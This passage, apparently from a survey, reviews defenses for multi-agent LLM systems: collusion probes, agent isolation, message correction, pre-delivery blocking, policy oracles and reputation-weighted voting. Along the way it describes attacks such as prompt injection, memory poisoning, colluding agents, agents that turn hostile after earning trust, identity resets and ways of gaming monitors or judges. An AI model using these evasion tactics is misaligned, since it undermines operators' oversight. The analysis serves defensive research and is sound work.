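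A related method has the same weakness. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, 2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, on committee discussions and combined the scores of all agents in a team. Without retraining, the best way of combining scores for each of four open models reached an AUC of 99% to 100% on a blackjack game in which players signaled secretly. The probes transferred only partly to collusion that arose without instructions. A probe that Mohsin and Rahman trained the same way separated colluders from honest agents but not from agents that had refused (AUC 46%).

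Activations contain some information beyond the prompt. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies so that it pursued the bad option without being told to. An improved probe, trained only on agents with written instructions, distinguished the fine-tuned agents from honest ones with an AUC above 99%. At its original threshold, though, it raised false alarms in 21% to 28% of honest runs. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected traces of the fine-tuning text rather than a goal.

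Research on single agents also distinguishes between encountering an injected instruction and acting on it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found internal signs that agents had encountered an injected instruction, though the agents remained vulnerable to it. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that hidden states at the tool's input revealed hijacked agents better than those at the function call. A defender can therefore stop some harmful actions before the agent commits to them.

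### Who can use these methods

AcMAS and the collusion probes need the activations of every agent they check. A defender can record these when running an open model on its own machines. Closed-model APIs usually return only text, so their customers cannot use these detectors. A defender also cannot record activations from agents that other organizations run. An outside operator could agree to share them, but a malicious one could send activations from an honest run instead.

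Xu and colleagues argue that the requirement suits companies that keep private data on local models and send harder tasks to commercial ones. AcMAS could then protect the local agents, including those that read messages from outside, but it could not inspect the commercial agents directly.

A-Trust needs internal access only to its reader model, which the defender can run locally, so it can check messages from any agent whose text the defender can see, including agents that run on closed models. However, the reader model has no access to anything the sender leaves out of the message, and access to that information is the main advantage of reading the sender's activations.

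## Isolating agents, repairing messages and blocking them before delivery

Once a detector has flagged an agent, the simplest response is to cut the agent's links. G-Safeguard cuts only the outgoing links, so a flagged agent can still read its neighbors' messages. *BlindGuard* describes cutting links in both directions, but its formula removes only the outgoing ones.

### What a cut leaves behind

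Suppose five agents, A to E, form a chain in which neighbors write to each other, so the graph has eight directed links. The detector flags C, the middle agent.

| Response | Links left | Agents that C can read | Can A and B exchange information with D and E? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | B and D | Yes, through C |
| Cut C's outgoing links | 6 | B and D | No |
| Cut C's links both ways | 4 | None | No |
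| Replace C with an honest agent | 8 | B and D | Yes, through the new C |
| Correct C's messages | 8 | B and D | Yes, through C |

Both cuts split the other four agents into two pairs. Leaving C's incoming links in place helps if C is honest but infected, because it can still read correct answers and change its own. If C is compromised, it can keep collecting what B and D write, so cutting the links in both directions is safer when messages contain secrets.

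The split does the most harm if the false claim spread before C's links were cut. Suppose D has already accepted the claim and repeats it to E, which now hears from no other agent. If E accepts it too, C, D and E outvote A and B, because C keeps its vote after losing its links.

Isolating an agent can disrupt communication more or less in other graphs than in the chain. In the star of eight agents, cutting the center's outgoing links leaves the other seven with no messages to read. In the complete graph, cutting one agent's incoming and outgoing links removes 14 of the 56 links, but the remaining seven can still read one another's messages.

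### Replacing attackers and correcting infected agents

INFA-Guard keeps the communication graph intact. It treats attackers and infected agents differently because only infected agents are likely to recover once most of the messages they read are sound.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish attackers from infected agents using the fact that an infected agent changes during the conversation. Their graph neural network receives three vectors for each agent: the embedding of its latest message, the difference from its previous message's embedding, and the average embedding over all rounds so far. Separate layers process early and late rounds. The network gives each agent two probabilities, $P_{\text{atk}}$ for being an attacker and $P_{\text{inf}}$ for being infected.

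Training also discourages the network from calling an agent infected if none of its neighbors looks suspicious. It adds a small multiple of this penalty, averaged over agents and rounds:

$$P_{i,\text{inf}}\,\Big(1-\max_{j \in N(i)} P_{j,\text{atk}}\Big)^2\Big(1-\max_{j \in N(i)} P_{j,\text{inf}}\Big)^2$$

The penalty is 0.52 when $P_{i,\text{inf}}$ is 0.8 and no neighbor scores above 0.1 on either probability, but it falls below 0.01 if one neighbor has an attack probability of 0.9.

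INFA-Guard applies the same idea when it runs. If it has labeled an agent infected but flagged none of that agent's neighbors, it checks how far away the nearest known attacker is and whether the agent's infection probability is rising. If the agent is more than two steps from any known attacker and its probability is not clearly rising, INFA-Guard relabels it as honest. Otherwise, it assumes that it missed the source and flags the most suspicious neighbor. Zhou and colleagues prove that every infected agent has a bad neighbor, but the proof assumes that honest agents never go wrong by themselves. An honest agent that makes its own mistake can therefore cause INFA-Guard to flag an innocent neighbor.

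INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. Infected agents stay, but a language model rewrites their replies. AgentXposed-Kick, the other isolation method, questions agents to find suspects and then removes them. The table shows the percentage of agents that were wrong or harmful after three rounds in random graphs of GPT-4o-mini agents.

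| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | AgentXposed-Kick | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 59.3 | 31.7 | 49.0 | 23.3 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 41.0 | 17.5 | 40.7 | 15.0 |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 18.0 | 6.7 | 35.7 | 6.7 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 67.5 | 13.1 | 50.3 | 2.1 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 38.3 | 18.0 | 25.3 | 6.1 |

INFA-Guard matched or beat both isolation methods on every attack, including with the larger model Qwen3-235B. Its advantage over G-Safeguard was small on MMLU and absent on GSM8K. On CSQA, majority-vote accuracy rose from 68.3% with G-Safeguard to 76.7% with INFA-Guard. Most of the team-level results are consistent with samples of 60 questions, and at that size the CSQA improvement amounts to about five questions.

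The three defenses also use different detectors, so the table does not separate the effect of the response from that of the detector. In a more direct test, an ablation, removing the replacement and rewriting step did more damage than removing any other component, and the share of bad agents rose to 12.9%.

Some of the benefit may come from the rewriter, because its prompt asks for the correct answer and it runs on GPT-4o, a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini agents whose replies it rewrites. Replacing agents suits debates better than teams of specialists. If a copy of the calculator replaces the researcher, for example, the team loses the facts that only the researcher could supply. If the detector mistakenly rates an attacker the least suspicious agent, INFA-Guard will copy the attacker.

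The defense uses few extra tokens, adding 7% to the agents' prompt tokens and 9% to their output tokens. But training requires labeled attacks, and the detector needs at least one round of messages before it can act.

### Correcting single sentences

A misleading message often contains true statements that other agents could use. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, which corrects only the sentences it labels incorrect. After each round, a language model acting as verifier labels every sentence of a reply as correct or incorrect, gives its confidence, and writes a correction for each error. STAR requires no training.

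An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the verifier's confidence over the sentences it marked as incorrect:

$$\Omega_i = \sum_{m:\, z_{i,m} = 0} \rho_{i,m}$$

Here $z_{i,m}$ is 0 if sentence $m$ is judged incorrect, and $\rho_{i,m}$ is the confidence in that judgment. If the score exceeds 0.3, STAR adds the corrections to the agent's reply before its neighbors read it in the next round. It also excludes the agent from the final vote.

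In one example, the question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer was "concert", but the attacker argued for "building". The verifier accepted two true sentences about power for lighting and sound, then rejected the conclusion that the building's needs came first. Its confidence was only 0.4, but that was enough to pass the threshold. The score is a sum, so two doubtful sentences at 0.2 each would also be enough. Honest agents that write long replies therefore run a higher risk of exclusion.

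Luo and colleagues tested STAR against attackers that cooperate. Two of the five agents in each team were malicious, and each saw the other's latest argument. An attacker endorsed its ally's argument if it found it strong, to create an appearance of agreement, and offered a new argument for the same wrong answer if it found it weak. Cooperation lowered the undefended teams' accuracy from 35.7% to 30.3%, averaged over three models and three question sets.

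Averaging the cooperative results in the same way gives the following accuracies:

| Defense | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| BlindGuard | 48% |
| G-Safeguard | 59% |
| STAR, vote exclusion only | 42% |
| STAR, corrections only | 63% |
| STAR, both | 70% |

The corrections contributed much more than the exclusion. In an unprotected discussion, attackers persuade some of the honest agents before the vote, and discarding the attackers' votes does not change those agents' minds. STAR was not the best defense in every test. On logic puzzles with GPT-5 Nano, it reached 41%, while G-Safeguard reached 52%. A verifier that cannot solve a puzzle has little basis for correcting an argument about it.

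STAR roughly doubled the number of tokens per question. It identified more than 70% of the malicious agents in every setting, but Luo and colleagues do not report how often it flagged honest ones. As with INFA-Guard's rewriter, it would be useful to compare the protected team with the verifier answering the question alone. If the verifier did as well, the discussion would use more tokens and add risk without improving accuracy.

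### Checking a message before delivery

STAR can correct a reply in time because its agents work in synchronized rounds. In Wang and colleagues' setup, agents speak in turn, so some neighbors have already received a message by the time it is checked at the end of the round. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how a message would affect the team and uses that estimate to decide whether to deliver it.

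SAIGuard first turns each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a vector. It attaches the candidate message to the recipient's vector and runs a two-layer graph neural network. Each layer represents one round of communication, so the network estimates how the message would affect agents up to two steps away without running a language model. A decoder trained only on clean runs then tries to reconstruct the resulting agent vectors and a summary vector for the whole team. Large errors mean the predicted state is unlike anything in the clean runs.

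To set the limit for these errors, SAIGuard collects the set $S$ of errors from clean runs and calculates

$$\tau = \text{median}(S) + k \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(S)$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from the median. The constant 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation, and $k$ is normally 3. SAIGuard stops a message if the error for the team or for any single agent exceeds its limit. If the message came from outside, SAIGuard blocks it. If someone altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again.

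The table gives average attack success rates over chains, trees, stars and random graphs of eight agents, three of them under attack.

| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (GSM8K) | 19.3% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Tool attack (InjecAgent) | 54.1% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Memory attack (PoisonRAG) | 51.2% | 39.7% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Altered messages (MMLU) | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
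| Average | 34.6% | 17.4% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

Average task accuracy was 89.8% with SAIGuard and 79.5% with G-Safeguard. Most of the improvement was against tool and memory attacks. Against prompt injection, G-Safeguard had the lower attack success rate when agents were connected in a star or a random graph.

The setup favors SAIGuard because it replaced the hostile prompts it detected with harmless ones before the targeted agents could become attackers, while the other defenses had to deal with agents that were already compromised. This advantage may not extend to an agent that was hostile from the start, since such an agent would probably write another attack if asked to rewrite its message.

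The simulation also seems to contribute little to detection. Removing it lowered F1 on memory attacks from 98.7% to 96.0%. Shi and colleagues justify the simulation with a pilot run in which a tool attack changed no agent's vector by more than 3% but changed the team's combined vector by 52%. If the combined vector is an average, this can happen only when the agents' vectors largely cancel one another out, so the gap between the two figures may reflect the averaging more than the spread of harm.

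To use SAIGuard, an operator needs recordings of clean runs, a separate embedding model and a graphics processor for some training (Shi and colleagues used only one). SAIGuard delays messages while it checks them, and Shi and colleagues do not report for how long.

### Checking actions against fixed rules

All these methods judge text, so an attacker may find a wording that passes. For actions such as deleting a file, a defender can add a check that ignores the wording. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested such a check in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a pipeline of four agents. A supervisor passes the task to a researcher, a validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor carries it out on a database of emails.

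The executor acts only if the approval carries a digitally signed token that is valid once and only for that task. A separate program, the policy oracle, must also confirm that the rules permit the action on the data involved. The oracle never reads the retrieved documents or the agents' arguments.

In the memory-poisoning test, the attacker replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything and signed the approvals with the real key. Without the oracle and token checks, all unsafe actions went ahead. With both checks, none went ahead, even though the validator remained fully compromised. The oracle alone gave the same protection, while the token alone gave none, because an attacker with the key can produce valid tokens. Tokens should still help against attackers without the key, but Safin and colleagues did not test this.

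The oracle's perfect score depends on having the right rules. In the main test, its rules came from the labels the researchers used to grade the actions. A list of permissions written without those labels also stopped every unsafe action, but the same group wrote both the list and the 60 tasks. Such an oracle also doesn't block false answers to questions, because answering is a permitted action.

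*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the coverage of the rules matters. It gives every agent a written contract that sets out its role, the message formats it accepts, forbidden content and permitted abilities. A central component also lists which agents may write to which others. Ordinary code checks routes, formats and abilities, and a language model judges whether a message's content fits the sender's and recipient's roles. Where an agent's software allows it, local guards also look for injected instructions and for tool calls that the user did not intend.

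Kachuee and colleagues ran six benchmarks, four of them with multi-agent systems. With agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra, the overall attack success rate depended on the active checks as follows:

| Active checks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Fixed rules only | 26.4% |
| Role and content checks only | 21.7% |
| Local guards only | 7.8% |
| Local guards plus role and content checks | 5.1% |
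| All | 4.8% |

Fixed rules made almost no difference because many attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. In one case, an attacker posing as a director expanded a request about one student to cover the records of all students. The request passed the format and ability checks, and only the judgment about roles stopped it. Safin and colleagues' rules worked because they covered the harmful actions themselves. An operator who can list those actions in advance should enforce the list in code and use text-based checks for the rest.

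The two systems also differ in what happens when a check does not finish. Safin and colleagues' executor acts only after a positive result. MAS-Guard lets the message through if the operator has set a time limit and the check exceeds it. An attacker who could slow the checks might exploit this.

### What a false alarm costs

False alarms add up quickly when a defense tests every agent in every round. Suppose a detector wrongly flags an honest agent 4% of the time and its errors are independent. In a team of eight honest agents, it will flag at least one agent in 62% of three-round runs. Permanently isolating every flagged agent would therefore remove an honest member in most runs.

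The loss from excluding an agent depends on its role. The earlier team of specialists could do without its critic while everyone was honest, but not its researcher. Excluding agents from a vote can also change the result. If three honest agents vote for the right answer and two attackers vote for the same wrong one, the right answer wins by one vote. Wrongly excluding one honest agent produces a tie, and excluding two lets the attackers win.

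Correcting a message usually disrupts the team less than isolating its sender, because the agent stays in the team and the rest of its message gets through. But a mistaken corrector may replace a true statement with a false one, which the recipients have reason to trust because it comes from the defense. Asking the sender to rewrite the message avoids this but requires one more model call. SAIGuard can therefore tolerate more false alarms for messages inside the team than a defense that isolates agents. Its limit of three deviations would stop about 1.2% of clean messages in a team of eight if the nine errors it checks were independent and normally distributed. In the complete graph, that would mean about two rewritten messages every three rounds.

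Blocking one necessary message can make a task fail without any visible error. In a test by Kachuee and colleagues, a user asked for a list of departments to be emailed. AgentDoG-1.5, a competing guard, blocked the message that carried the list between two agents. The last agent still sent the email, but it said the data were unavailable. A guard can also stop legitimate work when it correctly detects an attack. In another test, MAS-Guard blocked a request because it contained an injected instruction, so the legitimate research task in the same request was never done.

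In doubtful cases, MAS-Guard can warn the agent or ask the user to confirm. Across its benchmarks, MAS-Guard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-5.6 Terra agents completed only from 50.0% to 48.4%. AgentDoG, an earlier version of the competing guard, reduced it to 25.5%.

Fixed rules do not prevent false alarms by the agents. When Safin and colleagues hid a forged approval in a document, the validator blocked 49% of legitimate tasks. Adding an agent that removed such claims before they reached the validator reduced this to 7%. With this agent in place, the validator approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy oracle stopped them. The forged approvals were conspicuous, and subtler ones would be harder to remove.

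### Why containment is not recovery

Stopping an attacker's messages has no effect on agents that have already accepted them. In the tool attacks on GPT-4o-mini teams, the share of harmful agents under G-Safeguard rose from 9.3% after the first round to 13.1% after the third, even though the guard cut links after every round. With INFA-Guard, which also treats infected agents, the share fell from 6.2% to 2.1%.

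Infected agents may recover on their own, but slowly. With the recovery probability of 0.3 per round from the earlier contagion example, about a third of them would still be infected three rounds after all spread stopped. An agent that keeps the conversation in its context rereads the false claim every time it writes. Isolation may also have cut it off from the agents that could correct it.

To undo the harm, a defender has to find everything the hostile message influenced. Suppose C, in the chain of five, sends a false claim in round 1 and the defender discovers it after round 3. B and D could read the claim in round 2, and A and E could read their versions of it in round 3. The defender would have to discard six replies and run those agents again without the claim. In a complete graph of the same size, the defender would have to discard eight. If an agent has also saved the claim to shared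 memory, the defender must also repair the stored record, or the claim will return in a later session.

Rerunning agents can repair a discussion, but it cannot recall an email or make leaked data private again. Kachuee and colleagues also note that when another company runs an agent, MAS-Guard can monitor only the messages going in and out and cannot reverse what the agent has already done internally. A defense therefore needs to check irreversible actions before they happen, even if that delays the task.

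## Weighting agents by credibility and reputation

If a team isolates an agent by mistake, it loses that agent's contributions entirely. A less drastic defense keeps every agent but gives some answers less weight. It assigns each agent a number, called a credibility score or reputation, and updates it based on the agent's past performance.

### The log-odds vote

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, build on a rule that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982 for questions with two possible answers. An agent that is right with probability $p$ gets the weight

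$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The team adds up the weights behind each answer and returns the answer with the larger sum. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the agents err independently, no other rule is right more often. This is because each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by $p/(1-p)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

| Agent's accuracy | Weight |
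|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 18% | −1.52 |

Suppose the agent with 90% accuracy votes "true" and two agents with 60% accuracy vote "false". "True" wins by a weight of 2.20 to 0.81 and is correct with a probability of 80%. It would take six agents with 60% accuracy to outvote the better one. If the agent with 18% accuracy also votes "false", the probability that "true" is correct rises to 95%, because that agent's negative weight makes its vote evidence for "true". A vote from an agent that guesses at random would leave the probability at 80%.

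Reversing a vote is less useful when there are more options, because a vote against D does not show which of A, B and C is right. With $K$ options and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, an agent with accuracy $p$ gets a weight of $\log\frac{(K-1)p}{1-p}$, which is negative only when $p$ is below $1/K$. An agent that answers 30% of four-option questions correctly does better than chance, so it gets a small positive weight.

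An ordinary majority vote gives every agent the same positive weight. The log-odds rule improves on it only if the team knows how accurate each agent is, and published systems differ mainly in how they estimate that accuracy.

### A council with corrupted members

Stan and Napoletano applied the rule to councils of three models: Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Over three rounds, each agent could propose an answer, challenge another agent's move or concede to it. The method counts only which answers each agent supported or opposed, and ignores the wording of the arguments and the agents' stated confidence.

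It first measures each agent's reliability $r_i$, the share of its moves that favored the right answer, on questions with known answers. About 25 such questions were enough. It then adjusts the reliability to

$$\mu_i = b + \kappa\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the council's average and the constants $b$ and $\kappa$ come from tests on the labeled questions. The adjusted value, kept between 0.05 and 0.95, takes the place of $p$ in the log-odds formula.

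In one example, two corrupted agents argued that a true claim was false. The honest agent switched to their side in the second round and back in the third. The corrupted agents had measured reliabilities of 21% and 29%, which gave them weights of −0.55 and −0.24, while the honest agent's reliability of 60% gave it a weight of 1.12. An unweighted vote returned "false". Weighting all the moves gave "true" a probability of 89%, and two thirds of the evidence came from reversing the corrupted agents' moves.

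A more detailed version records which answers an agent tends to give for each correct answer. The table shows accuracy on true-or-false claims and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe.

| Questions | Corrupted agents (of three) | Majority vote | One reliability per agent | Full error pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 0 | 73.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Claims | 1 | 57.3% | 79.4% | 81.2% |
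| Claims | 2 | 36.9% | 73.4% | 89.2% |
| PubMedQA | 0 | 61.9% | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| PubMedQA | 1 | 44.2% | 60.8% | 74.4% |
| PubMedQA | 2 | 20.9% | 47.1% | 84.0% |

With the full error pattern, the council did better with two corrupted members than with none, largely because the attackers' prompts in the test included the correct answer and an instruction to argue against it. Reversing their votes therefore gave the council information that no honest member had. A real attacker often won't know the correct answer.

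An attacker can also lie selectively. In a simulation with two corrupted agents and a single reliability value for each agent, accuracy was 91.5% when all of the attackers' moves were false but only 68.4% when 40% were false. Partial lying keeps an agent's reliability near chance, so its votes carry little information in either direction.

The labeled record seems to matter more than the Bayesian calculation. A logistic regression trained on the same counts and labels reached 86.5% on claims with two corrupted agents and beat both Bayesian versions on MMLU's four-option questions.

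Weighting votes also does not undo persuasion that happens during discussion. When Stan and Napoletano used only the agents' first answers, from before any discussion, the accuracy of the version with one reliability per agent rose from 73.4% to 93.3% on claims with two corrupted agents. As in the earlier comparison of debate with voting, a team that only has to answer questions may do best without discussion.

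### Credibility from a judge's feedback

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, update the scores while the team works. Every agent starts at 0.5. After each question, the team receives a reward $r_t$ between −1 and 1 for its final answer, and each agent receives a contribution score $c_i$ for its influence on that answer. The credibility score then changes to

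$$\text{CrS}_t^{(i)} = \text{CrS}_{t-1}^{(i)}\,\big(1 + \eta\, c_i\, r_t\big)$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. If the answer was wrong, the agents that influenced it most lose the most credibility.

For agents that do not communicate, an agent's contribution is its Shapley value, the average change in the reward when its answer is added to those already included, taken over all possible orders. With five agents, this requires scoring the combined answers of up to 32 subsets. If the agents talk to one another, removing one would change what the others write, so the team would have to repeat the discussion for every subset. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead have an outside judge, GPT-4o mini, read the discussion and divide the credit among the agents. The agents never see the resulting scores, which makes the scores harder to manipulate.

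The published examples follow a slightly different formula. After one wrong answer, an agent with a contribution of 0.4 dropped from 0.456 to 0.447, while an agent with a contribution of zero rose from 0.484 to 0.494. The printed formula would have left the second agent's score unchanged. The numbers fit a version that sets $\eta$ to about 0.1 and replaces $c_i$ with its difference from the average contribution, so an agent that had no part in a wrong answer gains credibility.

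A coordinator model reads the answers and the agents' credibility scores, then writes the final answer. When agents do not communicate, the system averages the answers' embeddings, weighted by credibility, and picks the answer closest to the average. Unlike log-odds weights, these scores cannot become negative, so in a simple weighted vote, three attackers with scores of 0.4 would still beat two honest agents with scores of 0.5.

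The main tests used this ratio, with three attackers in each team of five, all prompted to introduce subtle errors. In randomly connected teams of Qwen2.5-7B agents, adding the scores to the coordinator raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% on GSM8K and from 17.5% to 43% on math and statistics questions from MMLU. Most other combinations of model, graph and task also improved, but Mistral 7B agents in a chain lost seven points on open-ended research questions.

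These attackers were weaker than one would expect from their number. A plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring on GSM8K, which would be impossible if three attackers consistently defended the same wrong answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues observed that attackers sometimes switched to the correct answer, perhaps because honest agents persuaded them. In another test, accuracy on the MMLU questions stayed at about 31% whether the team had one attacker or four, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

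### Checking the current answer as well

If an agent's weight depends only on its past answers, a new lie cannot lower that weight until after the vote. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three trusted agents that submit the wrong center of a circle and outvote seven correct agents with weaker records. Its system therefore evaluates every answer before counting it.

The quality $q_i$ of an answer depends on how well it agrees with the other answers and on a small language model trained to estimate whether it is correct. A second small network looks for signs of an attack, such as an attempt to override instructions, and contributes to a risk score $\rho_i$. The agent's weight for the current task is

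$$w_i = h_i\, e^{\,3(q_i - q_{\text{med}})\, -\, 8\rho_i}\, m_i$$

where $h_i$ is the weight from its past record, $q_{\text{med}}$ is the median quality, and $m_i$ adds penalties for blocked answers and recently flagged agents. If there is no sign of risk, an answer whose quality is 0.5 below the median keeps 22% of its agent's historical weight. A blocked answer of median quality keeps less than 0.001%.

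After the vote, MiniRep updates a long-term and a recent record for each agent. The recent quality score falls faster than it rises, and an agent flagged for a suspicious answer stays restricted for at least three tasks.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested MiniRep on teams of ten agents, three of them malicious, with seven kinds of attack. The agents answered independently, without debate. In each column, the table compares MiniRep with whichever of seven other voting and reputation methods did best.

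| Task | Best other, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (MATH), accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Programming (HumanEval Pro), tests passed | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| Emotion labels (GoEmotions), exact match | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Emotion labels (GoEmotions), F1 | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

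MiniRep's clear advantage is on math, where it is about 7.5 points ahead with or without an attack. This suggests that it is better at picking correct answers in general rather than at resisting attackers. It lost 4.8 points under attack, while Beta Reputation, a 2002 method that simply accumulates good and bad evidence, lost 0.9. The other reputation methods received the same correctness estimates, but only after each vote, so MiniRep's early access to them may explain much of its lead. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what each component adds.

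The tests more strongly support keeping some kind of record of agents' past performance. On programming tasks, the attacks lowered the success rate of an unweighted vote from 79.5% to 51.75%. The methods that used such a record all stayed above 70%.

### New agents and betrayed trust

A new agent has no record, so the designer has to choose a starting score. MiniRep starts new agents with a low score. If the established agents have long-term quality and correctness scores of 0.8, its formula, ignoring the risk terms, gives a newcomer about 1/60,000 of their historical weight. After 12 equally good answers, the newcomer still has about 2% of their weight. This protects the team from unknown agents, but it also gives almost no weight to a capable specialist agent that has just joined.

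A neutral starting score lets an agent with a bad record erase it by returning under a new name. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, all five agents had scores between 0.41 and 0.48, so an attacker that left and rejoined at 0.5 would have had the highest score in the team. All these systems therefore depend on agents keeping the same identity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues state this assumption and argue that a managed registry of agents can provide the information it requires.

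A patient attacker can keep its identity and earn trust before attacking. Stan and Napoletano tested two agents that were honest on all the labeled questions and then turned hostile. The weights favored these two agents, so the council's accuracy dropped to 17%, compared with 37% for a plain majority vote.

They recommend remeasuring reliability at regular intervals. Accuracy recovered to 45% when 20% of the labeled data came from after the betrayal, and to 56% when 30% did. The agents' error patterns also changed measurably by the 20% mark, which could serve as an alarm. Repeated measurement requires a steady supply of labeled questions that the agents cannot recognize as tests, because an attacker that could recognize them would answer only those honestly.

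Credibility scores can also react slowly. With the step size in Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, an agent with twice the average contribution loses about 2% of its score for each wrong answer, so its score would halve only after about 35 of them. Their attackers were hostile from the start, so the experiments do not show how much harm a trusted agent that turned hostile could do in that time.

MiniRep has the most direct test of betrayal. In one type of attack, three agents worked honestly for 30 tasks and attacked on the remaining 70. With strong models as the attackers, the success rates on all 100 programming tasks were:

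| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Unweighted vote | 45% |
| TrueSkill (a rating system for online games) | 51% |
| Beta Reputation | 75% |
| Moving average of past quality | 77% |
| EigenTrust (a reputation system for file-sharing networks) | 78% |
| MiniRep | 81% |

A simple moving average did almost as well as MiniRep, partly because the attackers struck on every task after turning hostile, so their scores had time to fall. Past records offer no protection against an attacker that waits for one important task, so the team must rely on checking the current answer. MiniRep's detector flagged only about 10% of the hostile programming answers and 35% of the hostile math answers, though its quality score can still reduce the weight of answers that the detector misses.

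### Shared errors and correct minorities

The log-odds rule assumes that agents make mistakes independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five copies with 70% accuracy disagree with one agent that has 95% accuracy. The copies' weights add up to 4.24, so they outvote the better agent, which has a weight of 2.94. But if the copies always make the same mistakes, they should count as one source with a weight of 0.85, and the better agent's answer should be chosen.

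MiniRep limits the total weight of $m$ agents that run on the same model. The group can have at most

$$1 + 0.15\,(\sqrt{m} - 1)$$

times the weight of its strongest member. Five copies therefore count as 1.19 agents, which would reverse the result in the example. The limit works only if the system knows which model each agent uses. It also treats models from different companies as independent.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that models from different companies also share errors. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. They ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

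An agent that disagrees with the majority would sometimes be right even if the agents' errors were independent. If three agents each answered 75% of four-option questions correctly and spread their mistakes evenly, the lone agent would be right in about 10% of 2–1 splits. On MMLU's science and math questions, the lone agent was right in 21%. The difference could come from shared training data, questions that are hard for every model, or agents persuading one another during the debate.

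Minority Sentinel decides when to overturn the majority. It describes each debate with 22 features, such as how often agents changed their minds, whether the minority offered new arguments and how many endorsements each side received. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features by rating the reasoning. A set of decision trees then estimates the probability that the minority is right, and the system switches to the minority's answer if this probability exceeds a threshold.

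| Method | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The judge found more of the correct minorities but reversed too many correct majorities. He, Qiao and colleagues attribute this to blind spots it shares with the debaters. To limit such mistakes, they chose thresholds that preserved at least 95% of the correct majority decisions. The 1.7-point gain may be overstated because they chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points.

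Minority Sentinel could let a single malicious agent defeat an honest majority, though its experiments included no malicious agents. A lone attacker that never changes its answer and keeps producing new arguments looks much like a correct minority. In six of the nine cases where the method wrongly overturned the majority, an honest but mistaken agent resembled a correct one in this way.

### Wrong judges and missing answer keys

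Credibility scoring depends on how accurately the judge rates each agent's contribution. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 teams on GSM8K fell by 54%. The smaller model misjudged contributions and sometimes returned only two scores for a team of five. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded programs that did not work. Teams with credibility scores solved 12% to 16% of these tasks, while a single agent solved 32%.

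Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest using several judges or a judge that checks its own calibration. They acknowledge that using a stronger judge has limits, because if it can reliably evaluate the work, it may be better to give it the task directly.

Even if agents cannot see the scores, an attacker could write messages meant to influence the judge, which reads the whole discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test this attack, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not test attackers who know how MiniRep's screening models work. The Bayesian council avoids the problem by ignoring the text of the arguments, but it needs labeled answers.

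The labels are essential when attackers may be in the majority. Stan and Napoletano tried a standard method that estimates reliability only from how often agents agree. With two corrupted agents out of three, it rated the attackers as the reliable agents and answered 17.5% of the claims correctly. Reversing all its answers would have given 82.5%, but the votes alone don't show which group is honest.

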